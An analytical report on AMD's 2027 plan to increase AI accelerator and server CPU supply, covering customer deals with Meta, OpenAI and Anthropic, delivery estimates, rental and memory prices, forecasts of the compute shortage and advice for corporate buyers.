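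In February, Vivek Arya of Bank of America valued Meta's warrant at roughly $30 billion. He asked Su why AMD needed to give up 10% of its equity if the product was so good. Su replied that the deal would add to AMD's earnings and that few customers buy on this scale.

The warrant is worth far more now. When AMD's market value passed $1 trillion in October, each share was worth about $600, making 160 million shares worth about $96 billion. If Meta earned them evenly over 6 gigawatts, it would get $16 billion in shares per gigawatt, which could be more than AMD charges for that gigawatt's accelerators. AMD hasn't published how many shares Meta earns with each gigawatt, but Meta and OpenAI have a strong incentive, which ordinary buyers can't match, to take every chip they can. If AMD's share price fell sharply, Meta would have less reason to buy beyond its first gigawatt, and AMD might have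 more chips to sell to others.

Tom's Hardware points out that in Anthropic's case, AMD is investing in its customer. That gives AMD its own reason to keep Anthropic supplied.

### How many accelerators a gigawatt can run

The conversion is:

accelerators = data-center power ÷ total power per accelerator

Judging by the power rating of the older MI355X, an MI455X probably needs 3 to 4 kilowatts, including its share of the CPUs, networking and cooling. One gigawatt would therefore run 250,000 to 333,000 of them, or about 3,500 to 4,600 Helios racks.

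UBS expects 1.9 million AMD accelerators in 2027, far more than 3 gigawatts could power at that rate. The definition of a gigawatt might explain the difference. AMD's filing refers to a "gigawatt equivalent" of its products, which could mean the power of the accelerators alone. If so, 3 gigawatts would mean 1.5 to 2 million accelerators at 1.5 to 2 kilowatts each, which fits the UBS estimate.

But a total of 750,000 to 1 million accelerators is more likely. AMD's 2027 revenue forecast leaves room for roughly $37 billion of accelerator sales, or about $12 billion per gigawatt, which agrees with the "double digit billions per gigawatt" that Su mentioned in February. If AMD sold 1.5 to 2 million accelerators for $37 billion, each would bring in only $19,000 to $25,000, an unlikely price in a shortage.

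### Where deliveries stand and what is left

By early November 2026, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had their first Helios racks online, according to Kovar. Not all of these racks were in regular use, since Meta was still testing its early systems, according to *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장* (박, 2026), which cites Reuters.

AMD's accounts also show that deliveries have started. *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar* (Colliander, 2026) reports that AMD recorded a $1,097 million charge in the third quarter for the OpenAI and Meta warrants. The charge was non-cash, but the two customers could eventually own about a sixth of AMD.

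Most of the first gigawatts will arrive in 2027. According to 财联社, AMD expects accelerators to bring in more revenue than server CPUs in the fourth quarter. If its other businesses stay at their third-quarter level, accelerator revenue will be a little over $6 billion. At $12 billion per gigawatt, that is about half a gigawatt of accelerators, including older models.

AMD would therefore start 2027 with about 2.5 gigawatts still to deliver to OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Subtracting that from the year's 3 gigawatts leaves half a gigawatt, or about 125,000 to 170,000 accelerators, for Microsoft, Oracle and everyone else.

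This is a rough estimate, mainly because the agreements give a start date for each first gigawatt but no end date. If Anthropic's deliveries continue into 2028, other buyers could get more in 2027. They could also get less, because AMD says OpenAI expects its deployments to accelerate throughout the year. Some of Microsoft's and Oracle's racks may run OpenAI's models, in which case the same chips would count toward both those companies' totals and OpenAI's.

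### Long-term contracts for server CPUs

Some CPU buyers are also reserving supply years ahead. Capacity's *Intel and AMD expected to lock in China CPU deal* (2026), citing a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, says Intel and AMD have discussed purchase commitments of two years or longer with some Chinese server customers. The agreements typically fix the number of CPUs but not the price.

Signing gives the buyer more certainty of supply and AMD a guaranteed customer, but AMD can still raise its prices. Price increases can be large, as some CPUs in China cost over 40% more in July than at the start of the year.

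These terms make shortages worse for buyers without a contract. Suppose AMD makes 100 CPUs and has promised 70 under contract. If production falls to 90, contract customers still get 70 and everyone else gets 20 instead of 30. A 10% fall in production therefore cuts supply to buyers without contracts by a third, and they have to outbid each other for what's left. If contract prices follow the market, those bids can raise the price for contract customers too.

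If AMD's production rises to 120 units and its contracts stay at 70, everyone else gets 50. AMD's planned CPU increase could therefore help smaller buyers quite a lot, provided large customers don't reserve most of it first.

Meta will be a lead customer for AMD's Venice server CPU and for Verano, a later one. Cloud companies were deploying Venice in the fourth quarter so that they could rent it out from early 2027. The reported terms apply only to China, and AMD may offer different ones elsewhere.

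### From a shipped chip to a working data center

A Helios rack can't run until its manufacturer has all the parts, even if the accelerators arrive on time. TBR's *AMD Enters the Execution Phase of its Full-stack AI Strategy* (2026) describes switches that connect the 72 accelerators within a rack, network cards that connect the rack to others, and separate processors for storage and security. After assembling the rack, the manufacturer has to test it as a single system, because the accelerators work on the same task and constantly exchange data.

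AMD's inventory reached $11.5 billion in the third quarter, mostly to prepare for data-center sales, according to 财联社. At a 55% gross margin, the $17 billion of revenue AMD expects in the fourth quarter would cost about $7.7 billion to produce, so the inventory would cover about four and a half months of sales at that rate. This protects AMD against short interruptions, but it also means many parts wait months before they reach a customer.

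Su said in November that four more manufacturers, HPE, Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro, would begin shipping Helios systems in the fourth quarter. This should help buyers who normally order from these companies, although all four still depend on AMD for accelerators.

The rack then needs a building with enough power and cooling. When an analyst asked Su whether customers would have the land and financing for about 3 gigawatts in 2027, she said AMD had good visibility into land, power and other infrastructure. Her answer, as Kovar reports it, didn't address financing. 财联社 lists money, power and data-center space among the limits on how fast AMD's largest customers can expand.

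If one customer's data center is late, AMD could offer that customer's chips to another. This will be harder with Meta's chips, because Meta is getting a custom version of the accelerator. AMD's finance chief, Jean Hu, said in February that the custom version needed no additional tape-out, the step in which a designer sends a new die's design to the factory. AMD could therefore probably still redirect the dies before packaging, but the finished accelerators would be less useful to other customers.

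Customers also have to adapt their software. Most AI software was written for Nvidia's accelerators and uses CUDA, Nvidia's programming tools. AMD's equivalent is ROCm. Frameworks such as PyTorch handle many of the differences, so a developer may not need to rewrite a whole application. But TBR notes that some code still has to be specific to each company's chips, especially where speed matters.

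AI is making this work much faster. According to 财联社's account of the November call, one Anthropic engineer used Claude to get the company's latest model running well on an MI355X rack in a weekend. AMD also says its new ROCm tools can cut performance tuning from weeks to hours. Other companies will probably need longer than Anthropic, which already knew AMD's hardware and has unusually skilled engineers. Still, software looks like a smaller obstacle than it was a year or two ago.

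Few of these delays have actual measurements behind them. The table separates what had happened by early December 2026 from what companies expected.

| Step | Evidence | Measured or expected |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the first racks running | Five customers had racks online by early November, probably within about two months of the first shipments | Measured roughly, for a small number of racks |
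| Shipments by HPE, Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro | AMD expected them in the fourth quarter | Expected |
| Space and power for 2027 | AMD says it has planned the sites with customers | Expected |
| Moving a model to AMD's chips | Anthropic took a weekend | Measured once, on the older MI355X |
| Moving an ordinary company's software | TBR says some chip-specific work remains | Expected, with no estimate of the time |

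The first two months are a poor guide to how long a full gigawatt will take. AMD's engineers could give the first racks a lot of attention, but a gigawatt requires installing thousands of racks and connecting them to each other.

### Whether smaller companies benefit

Renting is the most promising way for a smaller company to use a Helios rack. Microsoft plans to offer Helios through its Azure cloud, which TBR sees as a route to businesses that can't install the racks themselves. But Microsoft also wants Helios for its own AI services and for running the most advanced models, and it can't rent out the racks it uses for those purposes. eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026) warns that tight supply can leave cloud customers with fewer accelerators to rent and longer waits for reserved capacity, though it gives no measurements.

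Many companies pay to use a model that someone else runs, so they don't need to rent accelerators. Anthropic says it needs AMD's racks partly to meet demand from its customers. If the racks let Anthropic raise its usage limits or respond faster, a small business could benefit without dealing with AMD or ROCm. Most small companies would probably notice AMD's increase this way, but its effect would be hard to separate from that of Anthropic's other chips.

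AMD also sells the MI350P, an accelerator that smaller companies can install themselves. It fits into existing air-cooled servers, so a buyer doesn't need a new data center. It can't replace a Helios rack for the largest models, but it may be enough for a company that wants to run a smaller model on its own premises.

The indirect benefit to other buyers is less certain. If OpenAI or Meta buys more chips from AMD, it might buy fewer from Nvidia, leaving more for others. Meta and Anthropic both say they want a wider mix of hardware, which would make it easier for them to switch between suppliers.

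A company that is short of compute will use AMD's chips in addition to Nvidia's. Suppose an AI lab wants 100 units of compute and can get only 70 from its existing suppliers. If AMD provides 20 more, the lab has 90 and still wants everything its existing suppliers can deliver. It would buy fewer chips from them only if AMD provided more than 30 units.

Large AI companies still seem to be short of compute. AMD said in December that its customers needed more than it was forecasting, and none of the three agreements requires a customer to give up other suppliers' chips. Smaller companies might gain more from older accelerators. A lab that moves its work to new racks may stop renting some older ones, which cloud companies can then rent to someone else. But if the lab has enough work for both, it will probably keep the older racks.

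### Why PC and console buyers are unlikely to gain

Su's promise was about data-center chips, according to TechRadar's *AMD CEO vows to 'substantially increase' chip supply in 2027*. Greenbaum (2026), in *AMD To Increase Supply Of GPU And CPU Chips*, adds that AMD hasn't reassured consumers about the supply of ordinary processors and graphics cards. AMD expects industry-wide PC shipments to fall by at least 10% in 2027 as expensive memory pushes up prices, so it has little reason to move scarce wafers back to PCs. Its gaming revenue fell 40% in the third quarter, but 财联社 attributes this mainly to lower sales of console chips, a decline AMD expected at this stage of the consoles' life cycle.

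## Prices and waiting times in 2027: the forecasts and the case against them

Buyers of AI compute will probably face high prices and long waits through the first half of 2027, with some relief possible in the second half. Network World published roughly this forecast the day after Su spoke in Taipei, and most prices and bookings since then are consistent with it. Its figures for lead times and list prices have weaker support. A modest slowdown in demand could end the shortage sooner and would help buyers more than all the capacity AMD plans to add.

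### What Network World's experts expected

Singal was writing for chief information officers, the executives who decide what computing a company buys. Singal expected AMD's increase to improve their access to AI compute eventually and to give them an alternative to Nvidia, but not to end the shortage immediately.

The article based this on warnings about late capacity and HBM4 yields from Faruqui and from Jain, who heads EIIRTrend & Pareekh Consulting. Singal added that large cloud companies were reserving TSMC's packaging lines for themselves.

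A Russian article that makes the same points in the same order, Open Systems' *AMD планирует кратно нарастить поставки процессоров и графических карт* (2026), also gives a timetable, which it attributes to unnamed experts:

| Period | Expected supply | Expected prices |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2027 | Acute shortage of accelerators, memory, packaging, data-center space and power | High |
| Second half of 2027 | Moderate relief as new packaging lines open | Slight reductions, in stages |
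| 2028 or later | Capacity grows across the whole supply chain | First larger correction |

The forecast for the first half of 2027 is the least likely to be wrong. Accelerators take months to make, so suppliers have probably already assigned the wafers and memory for most of those that customers will install by June.

The second-half forecast relies too heavily on packaging. New packaging lines, including Powertech's, should open around the middle of the year, but they can't relieve a shortage of HBM4, and memory makers will take longer to add capacity. Sean (2026), in *Intel's CEO says memory costs 6-7x more; Micron keeps an 87% margin*, reports that the memory maker Micron will start the first wafers at its new Idaho factory only around mid-2027. Few of those chips will reach a server that year. Relief in the second half is therefore more likely for AMD's server CPUs, which need the packaging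 but not the HBM, than for its accelerators.

Open Systems also repeats three estimates from the consulting firm Primus Partners:

- In 2026, high-end GPUs for corporate data centers took 36 to 52 weeks to arrive, and this will continue in early 2027.
- As a result, GPUs will cost 25–35% more than their list prices.
- Premium cloud reservations, such as Amazon's EC2 Capacity Blocks, have already become 15–25% more expensive.

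The article doesn't explain how Primus arrived at any of them, so they need checking against other evidence.

### Are the waits really 36 to 52 weeks?

If Primus is right, a company that orders accelerators on December 5, 2026 will get them between mid-August and early December 2027. The experts expect relief in those same months. Any improvement would show up first in the delivery dates sellers quote for new orders.

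The closest earlier measurement is from April 2026, when SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* surveyed companies that rent out accelerators. Lead times for new deployments of Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators were about two to four months, running into June and July, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. Of the providers asked for as few as 64 H100s or H200s, half had none left. Some renters were dividing up their clusters and subletting the pieces.

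Those waits are much shorter than 36 weeks, but they are for renting chips that the rental company has often ordered long before offering them. A company buying its own servers has to wait the full time from order to delivery.

By autumn, customers faced longer waits for large rentals than any Primus describes. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the large blocks of capacity that its cloud business, AWS, sells under long commitments were largely sold out through 2027, with part of 2028 allocated, according to InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold Out Through 2027, With On Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026). A customer who asked for such a block in November 2026 could wait about 14 months. AWS keeps some capacity back for customers who rent by the hour, but InfoQ also found engineers complaining that they couldn't always get even ordinary servers by the hour, at AWS or at other providers.

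HPE reported 40-week waits for memory, which are within Primus's range, and a server can't ship without memory. An article that the stockbroker Webull republished in the spring put the longest delivery times for server CPUs at about six months.

A wait of 36 to 52 weeks is believable for a company without a special contract, but none of the other evidence measures the same thing as Primus, so the range is better read as one firm's estimate than as a market average.

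More accelerators wouldn't shorten all of these waits. Amazon is allegedly receiving billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia racks every month even though some of its sites lack the electricity to run them, according to TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026). If that is true, part of the wait at AWS is due to a shortage of power, and faster deliveries from AMD would only add to the idle racks.

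### What buyers are paying

The estimate for cloud reservations has the best support of the three. AWS sells Capacity Blocks, which let a customer reserve a group of accelerators for a fixed period. In mid-2026 it raised their price by 20% for its most powerful Nvidia machines, citing supply and demand, according to the newsletter ARPU. That increase is in the middle of Primus's range, but it is one decision by one seller, and Primus may have had it in mind when making the estimate.

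The 25–35% premium over list price is the hardest to check. Chip designers negotiate most large accelerator sales privately, so it isn't obvious which list price Primus means. The best recent evidence is about complete servers. Ferreira (2026), in *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%*, reports that manufacturers were raising prices by as much as 45% months after customers had signed contracts, and that financial firms were paying because they valued the compute so highly. But the increases were caused by the price of memory, which had tripled the cost of some CPU servers, so a buyer in 2027 may well pay a third more than expected for a server without paying any premium for its accelerators.

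Rental prices are easier to follow because they change every week and several companies publish them. Most of these prices are for Nvidia chips, mainly the older H100 and the Blackwell B200 and B300.

The investor Tomasz Tunguz followed B200 prices through the spring using a rental price index from the company Ornn. In mid-April, his *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI* (2026) reported a 48% rise in 60 days. Soon afterwards he found that the price had more than doubled in six weeks. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares what H100 customers paid in October with what sellers advertised. The latest readings are from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

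| Date in 2026 | Accelerator | Price per hour | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early March | B200 | $2.31 | Ornn index |
| April | B200 | $4.95 | Ornn index |
| Mid-October | H100 | $2.74 | Actual transactions |
| Mid-October | H100 | $3.53 | Median advertised price |
| November 28 | B200 | $9.52 | Implied rental price |
| November 28 | B300 | $10.85 | Implied rental price |

The April and November figures for the B200 may come from different methods, so they aren't enough to conclude that its price nearly doubled. The choice of method can make a large difference, since in October sellers advertised the chip for 29% more than customers were paying. That gap is as large as the premium over list price that Primus describes.

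The direction of rental prices is clearer than the size of the change. The B200's price rose 4.7% in the last week of November, and the H100 and H200 also rose. Old accelerators normally get cheaper as better ones arrive, so a rising price for the H100, a 2022 chip, is a strong sign of scarcity. The main exception is the B300, which fell 5.7% that week. One week is too short to show a trend, but the B300 is the most expensive chip in the table, and buyers who think it overpriced can rent a B200 instead.

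Few of these indexes cover AMD's chips. In early September, the lowest prices on GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* were $1.11 an hour for the MI300X, $4.50 for the MI355X and $3.06 for the B200. Fewer companies rent out the MI355X than the B200, which makes a low price less likely, so the gap isn't evidence that customers value the MI355X more. If AMD's capacity increase reaches the rental market in 2027, the lowest MI355X price should be one of the first to fall.

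### What investors' commentators argue

Much of the other commentary on AMD's supply is written for investors. In April, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Forget Nvidia* (2026) argued that a shortage of CPUs could make AMD's shares soar, partly because investors were still focused on Nvidia. It cited Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who called manufacturing bottlenecks a "2-3 year problem." After Su's trip, Insider Monkey's *AMD’s Biggest Problem Is No Longer Demand* said AMD had plenty of customers and only needed more chips to sell them.

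When customers can't get all the CPUs they want, AMD can sell every one it makes and charge more for each. In *AMD & Intel Are Reportedly Considering to Raise Server CPU Prices*, Wccftech's Zuhair cites the investment bank KeyBanc's estimate that AMD and Intel had sold all their server CPUs for the year and were considering price increases of up to 15%. According to the article on Webull, CPU prices had risen by 10–15% on average by the spring.

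Shareholders who followed this advice have done well so far. AMD was worth a little over $500 billion in April, just over a tenth of Nvidia's $5 trillion, and by October AMD had passed $1 trillion. But the same argument is weaker in December, because the share price already reflects the shortage.

A shortage also helps AMD less than it helps its suppliers. AMD reported an adjusted gross margin of 56% for the third quarter and expects about 55% in the fourth, according to *AMD强势安抚华尔街AI焦虑* (2026), a Chinese financial news article from 金融界. The article points to the cost of memory, packaging and complete racks. Micron's gross margin is 87%, according to Sean. AMD's margin would be rising if it could keep all the extra money customers are willing to pay, but memory makers seem to be taking much of it.

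Each of these commentators has something to gain. 24/7 Wall St. and Insider Monkey depend on readers looking for shares to buy, and Insider Monkey sells investment newsletters. KeyBanc and Webull earn money when clients trade. Tunguz, who quotes a Bank of America projection that demand will exceed supply through 2029, invests in startups. Huang sells the scarce chips. Jain, Faruqui and Primus have less at stake in AMD's share price, though consultants benefit when companies find the market hard to navigate.

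The forecasts may still be right, but they lean toward scarcity, since almost nobody in this group would profit from predicting a glut. Prices deserve more weight, as do forecasts from people who have to buy the chips.

### Why more supply need not lower prices

In the earlier example, sellers worldwide deliver 100 units of computing power in 2026 and 250 in 2027, including 10 from AMD's growth. If buyers wanted 110 units in 2026, 10 went unfilled. Those buyers will want 275 units in 2027 if demand also grows 2.5-fold, but only 242 if it grows 2.2-fold.

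| Demand in 2027 | Without AMD's growth (240 units) | With AMD's growth (250 units) |
|---|---|---|
| 275 | Short by 35 | Short by 25 |
| 242 | Short by 2 | Surplus of 8 |

In the first row, AMD's chips reduce the shortage considerably, but it is still larger than it was in 2026. In the second row, they turn a slight shortage into a surplus. AMD adds the same capacity in both rows, but demand grows by 150% in the first and 120% in the second. Nobody can forecast AI demand precisely enough to choose between those growth rates, and the difference between them is 33 units, more than three times what AMD adds.

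In the table, all of AMD's growth counts as new world supply. If rivals would otherwise have used half of the parts needed for that growth, AMD adds only 5 units. The shortage in the first row is then 30 units, and the surplus in the second is 3.

A smaller shortage doesn't guarantee lower prices, either. In the first row, buyers still want another 25 units at the end of the year and are bidding against each other to get them. Those who value compute most will pay more to avoid going without, and if their businesses are growing, they may pay more than they did in 2026.

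In a shortage, sellers often use a waiting list instead of charging as much as they could, because they want to keep their customers. When supply improves, the list gets shorter first, and the price may not fall until the list is nearly gone. AMD's increase could cut the wait for an accelerator from 40 weeks to 25, which would be a real benefit to buyers, without lowering the price.

AMD's costs are also going up. TrendForce expects the average price of HBM to rise 122% in 2027, from $1.67 to $3.70 per gigabit, according to Sean (2026), in *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*. HBM4 will cost between $3 and $5.50. The 432 gigabytes in an MI455X are 3,456 gigabits, so the memory alone would cost:

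3,456 × $3 to $5.50 = about $10,400 to $19,000 per accelerator

AMD's revenue outlook and planned deployments suggest that it will receive roughly $37,000 to $49,000 per accelerator. Even at TrendForce's average price, memory would take up a quarter to a third of that. AMD may have fixed its memory prices earlier and on better terms, but it has little room to cut accelerator prices while memory, their largest component, is becoming more expensive.

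The price of a chip can still be misleading, because each new chip does more work. The MI355X costs about $10,000 to $12,000 per H100-equivalent. If AMD gets $37,000 to $49,000 for an MI455X, which counts as about ten H100s, the price per H100-equivalent falls to between $3,700 and $4,900. These are rough estimates based on peak speeds, and real programs will gain less. But buyers who can get an MI455X could pay much more per chip and still pay less than half as much for the same computing power. The experts' forecast of high GPU prices through 2027 may therefore be right but still be a poor guide to what AI compute costs the companies that get the new chips first.

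### The case for earlier easing

The shortage could end sooner than the experts expect because the gap between demand and supply is fairly small relative to either, and both are growing fast. In the example, demand can more than double and still leave a surplus if supply grows a little faster. For the shortage to end early, something would have to slow demand or speed up supply by enough in the next few months.

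Packaging may expand faster than planned. *傳2027年CoWoS月產能至少20萬片 設備廠苦等台積訂單分配完畢* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reports that builders were working around the clock on nearly all of TSMC's new factories in July, and that TSMC had told suppliers early in the year to expect much larger equipment orders for 2027. Faster expansion would help, but memory and N3 wafers would soon become the limit. Substrate buyers don't seem to expect a glut. *AI chip demand revives co-investment deals as ABF substrate capacity fills* (Wang, 2026) reports that Nvidia, AMD and the largest cloud companies have been reserving substrates through 2028 and asking suppliers to plan expansions for 2029 and 2030.

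Export controls could free up chips much faster than a new factory can make them. Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, argues that new American curbs on Chinese companies, including on their remote use of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, may leave more accelerators for American AI labs in the short term. The curbs would remove some buyers without adding to the world's computing power.

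More efficient AI could also reduce demand. AI companies bill most business customers by the token, a fragment of a word that the model reads or writes. The price firms actually pay per token fell 41% between March and early September, according to data from the payments company Ramp cited in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026). If the same work needs fewer accelerators, AI companies might order fewer.

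Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, shows that token prices fell this year while GPU rents rose. Suppose, for example, that an accelerator rents for $5 an hour and produces 10 million tokens in that time, so a million tokens cost 50 cents. If better software and smaller models raise its output to 30 million tokens an hour, and the rent rises 80% to $9, a million tokens cost 30 cents, which is 40% less than before. Cheaper tokens encourage customers to use more of them, and in 2026 that extra use was apparently enough to keep every accelerator busy.

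This could change if token prices fall because customers are refusing to pay. In June, 叶's *Token烧不动了？* described a token price index from the data company Silicon Data that had more than doubled since December and then slipped. The strategist Andreas Steno Larsen warned that continued weakness could end the boom in memory and data centers, because AI companies pay for new chips partly with token revenue. Some of the demand was also waste. One company reportedly spent $500 million on Claude in one month because it had set no limit on its employees' use. Amazon withdrew an internal ranking of AI use after employees gave AI pointless tasks to climb it. Companies can cut this spending in weeks without losing anything they need.

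Larsen's warning was early at best, since rents were still rising on most chips more than five months later. Techzine's *GPU prices are sky-high, but poised to collapse* was further off. It predicted in October 2025 that rental prices would fall steeply, but by the following April the B200's rental price had doubled in six weeks. The forecast did have some basis, because one type of H100 rental had become 88% cheaper between January 2024 and September 2025, which shows how fast these prices can fall once supply catches up.

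A fall in AI investment is the most serious possibility, because so much of the demand comes from a few companies. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic are due to receive most of AMD's accelerators in 2027. If one of them postponed a gigawatt of capacity, AMD would have 250,000 to 333,000 accelerators to sell to someone else, about twice as many as it will probably have for all its other customers.

There are some early signs of this. Parekh reports that Anthropic is handing back chips and that SpaceX has cut its rent for Blackwell accelerators from $15.50 to about $11 an hour. Meta has talked of leasing out some of its computing power, and ARPU quotes the technology critic Ed Zitron, who takes this as a sign that Meta built too much.

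Each sign has a less dramatic explanation. SpaceX's new price is still above the $9.52 for a B200 and close to the $10.85 for a B300, so SpaceX may only have given up a premium that customers no longer had to pay. Anthropic has AMD's racks and other new hardware on the way, so it could be replacing expensive rentals with cheaper capacity of its own. That would help other renters without any fall in total demand. Companies sublet computing power even in April, when it was extremely scarce, so Meta's plan doesn't prove that it has too much. ARPU notes that a real glut would push rents down, and in mid-2026 they were going up.

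Investment could still fall despite AMD's excellent results. Chip companies get paid while their customers are still building, so AMD's revenue can keep growing for some time after those customers begin to doubt that the spending will pay off. 金融界 reports that investors were already asking about the returns on this spending before AMD announced its third-quarter results.

The evidence favors the experts' timetable for now. AWS's bookings, the rise in B200 and H100 rents, and AMD's customers all suggest demand still exceeds supply, and only the B300 and SpaceX prices clearly fell in November. But long bookings protect against a downturn less than they seem to, because a company that has reserved too much capacity can rent it out again. If several large companies did so at once, rents could fall months before new factories, AMD's or anyone else's, made a difference.

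### What corporate buyers should do

Open Systems ends by advising companies that need AI compute to estimate their needs under several growth scenarios, reserve capacity for critical work, use the cloud for unexpected needs and avoid depending on a single GPU supplier. It also recommends judging a purchase by what it costs to do the work, not just by the price of the GPU. eWeek gave similar advice in June, recommending flexibility across accelerators, cloud contracts and a company's own data centers, and warning buyers not to treat the shortage as a temporary purchasing problem.

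Reserving capacity for critical work makes sense when large blocks are sold out a year ahead, but companies risk reserving too much for too long. Aran Khanna of Archera says AI is forcing companies into multiyear GPU commitments (Stevens, 2026, *Cloud cost management gets insurance backing in the AI era*). Archera sells insurance-backed cloud commitments, so it gains when customers worry about them, but the risk is real. Renting one B200 around the clock for two years at $9.52 an hour costs about $167,000. If the market price halved after the first year, a company with a fixed contract would pay about $42,000 more than one that could renegotiate.

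The experts' forecast that prices will correct in 2028 is a good argument for shorter contracts. If they are right, a two-year contract signed in early 2027 would commit the buyer to shortage prices after the shortage ends. A one-year contract, or one that lets the buyer renegotiate when market prices fall, is worth a somewhat higher hourly price. When thousands of companies follow the same advice and reserve capacity just in case, they also make the shortage worse, and some of that demand will disappear as soon as they feel safe.

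Relying on the cloud for unexpected needs works well when cloud companies have spare machines, but it is risky because a sudden request is most likely to fail in the months when many other customers are making one too. In November, engineers were having trouble getting ordinary AWS servers. A company that can't wait should reserve at least a small amount of capacity and set up its less urgent work so that it can run at night or stop when capacity is short.

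Using a second GPU supplier gives a company a place in another queue and some bargaining power. AMD's capacity increase makes this more practical than it was in 2026, especially for companies that can use the MI350P in their existing servers or rent Helios through Azure. A second supplier offers much less protection against a failure further up the supply chain, because AMD and Nvidia both rely on TSMC and the same few memory makers. The company also has to keep its software working on both kinds of chip, which may not be worthwhile for a small company.

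Above all, a company should compare accelerators by cost per task, whether or not the shortage ends. If one rents for $5 an hour and completes 100 tasks in that hour, and another rents for $9 and completes 300, the first costs 5 cents a task and the second 3 cents. The company should test its own tasks on both before signing a contract, because advertised speeds rarely match the speed of a particular program. It should also try a smaller model. Because token prices are falling while GPU rents rise, many companies will save more by changing how they use AI, or by paying for someone else's model, than by waiting for cheaper accelerators.
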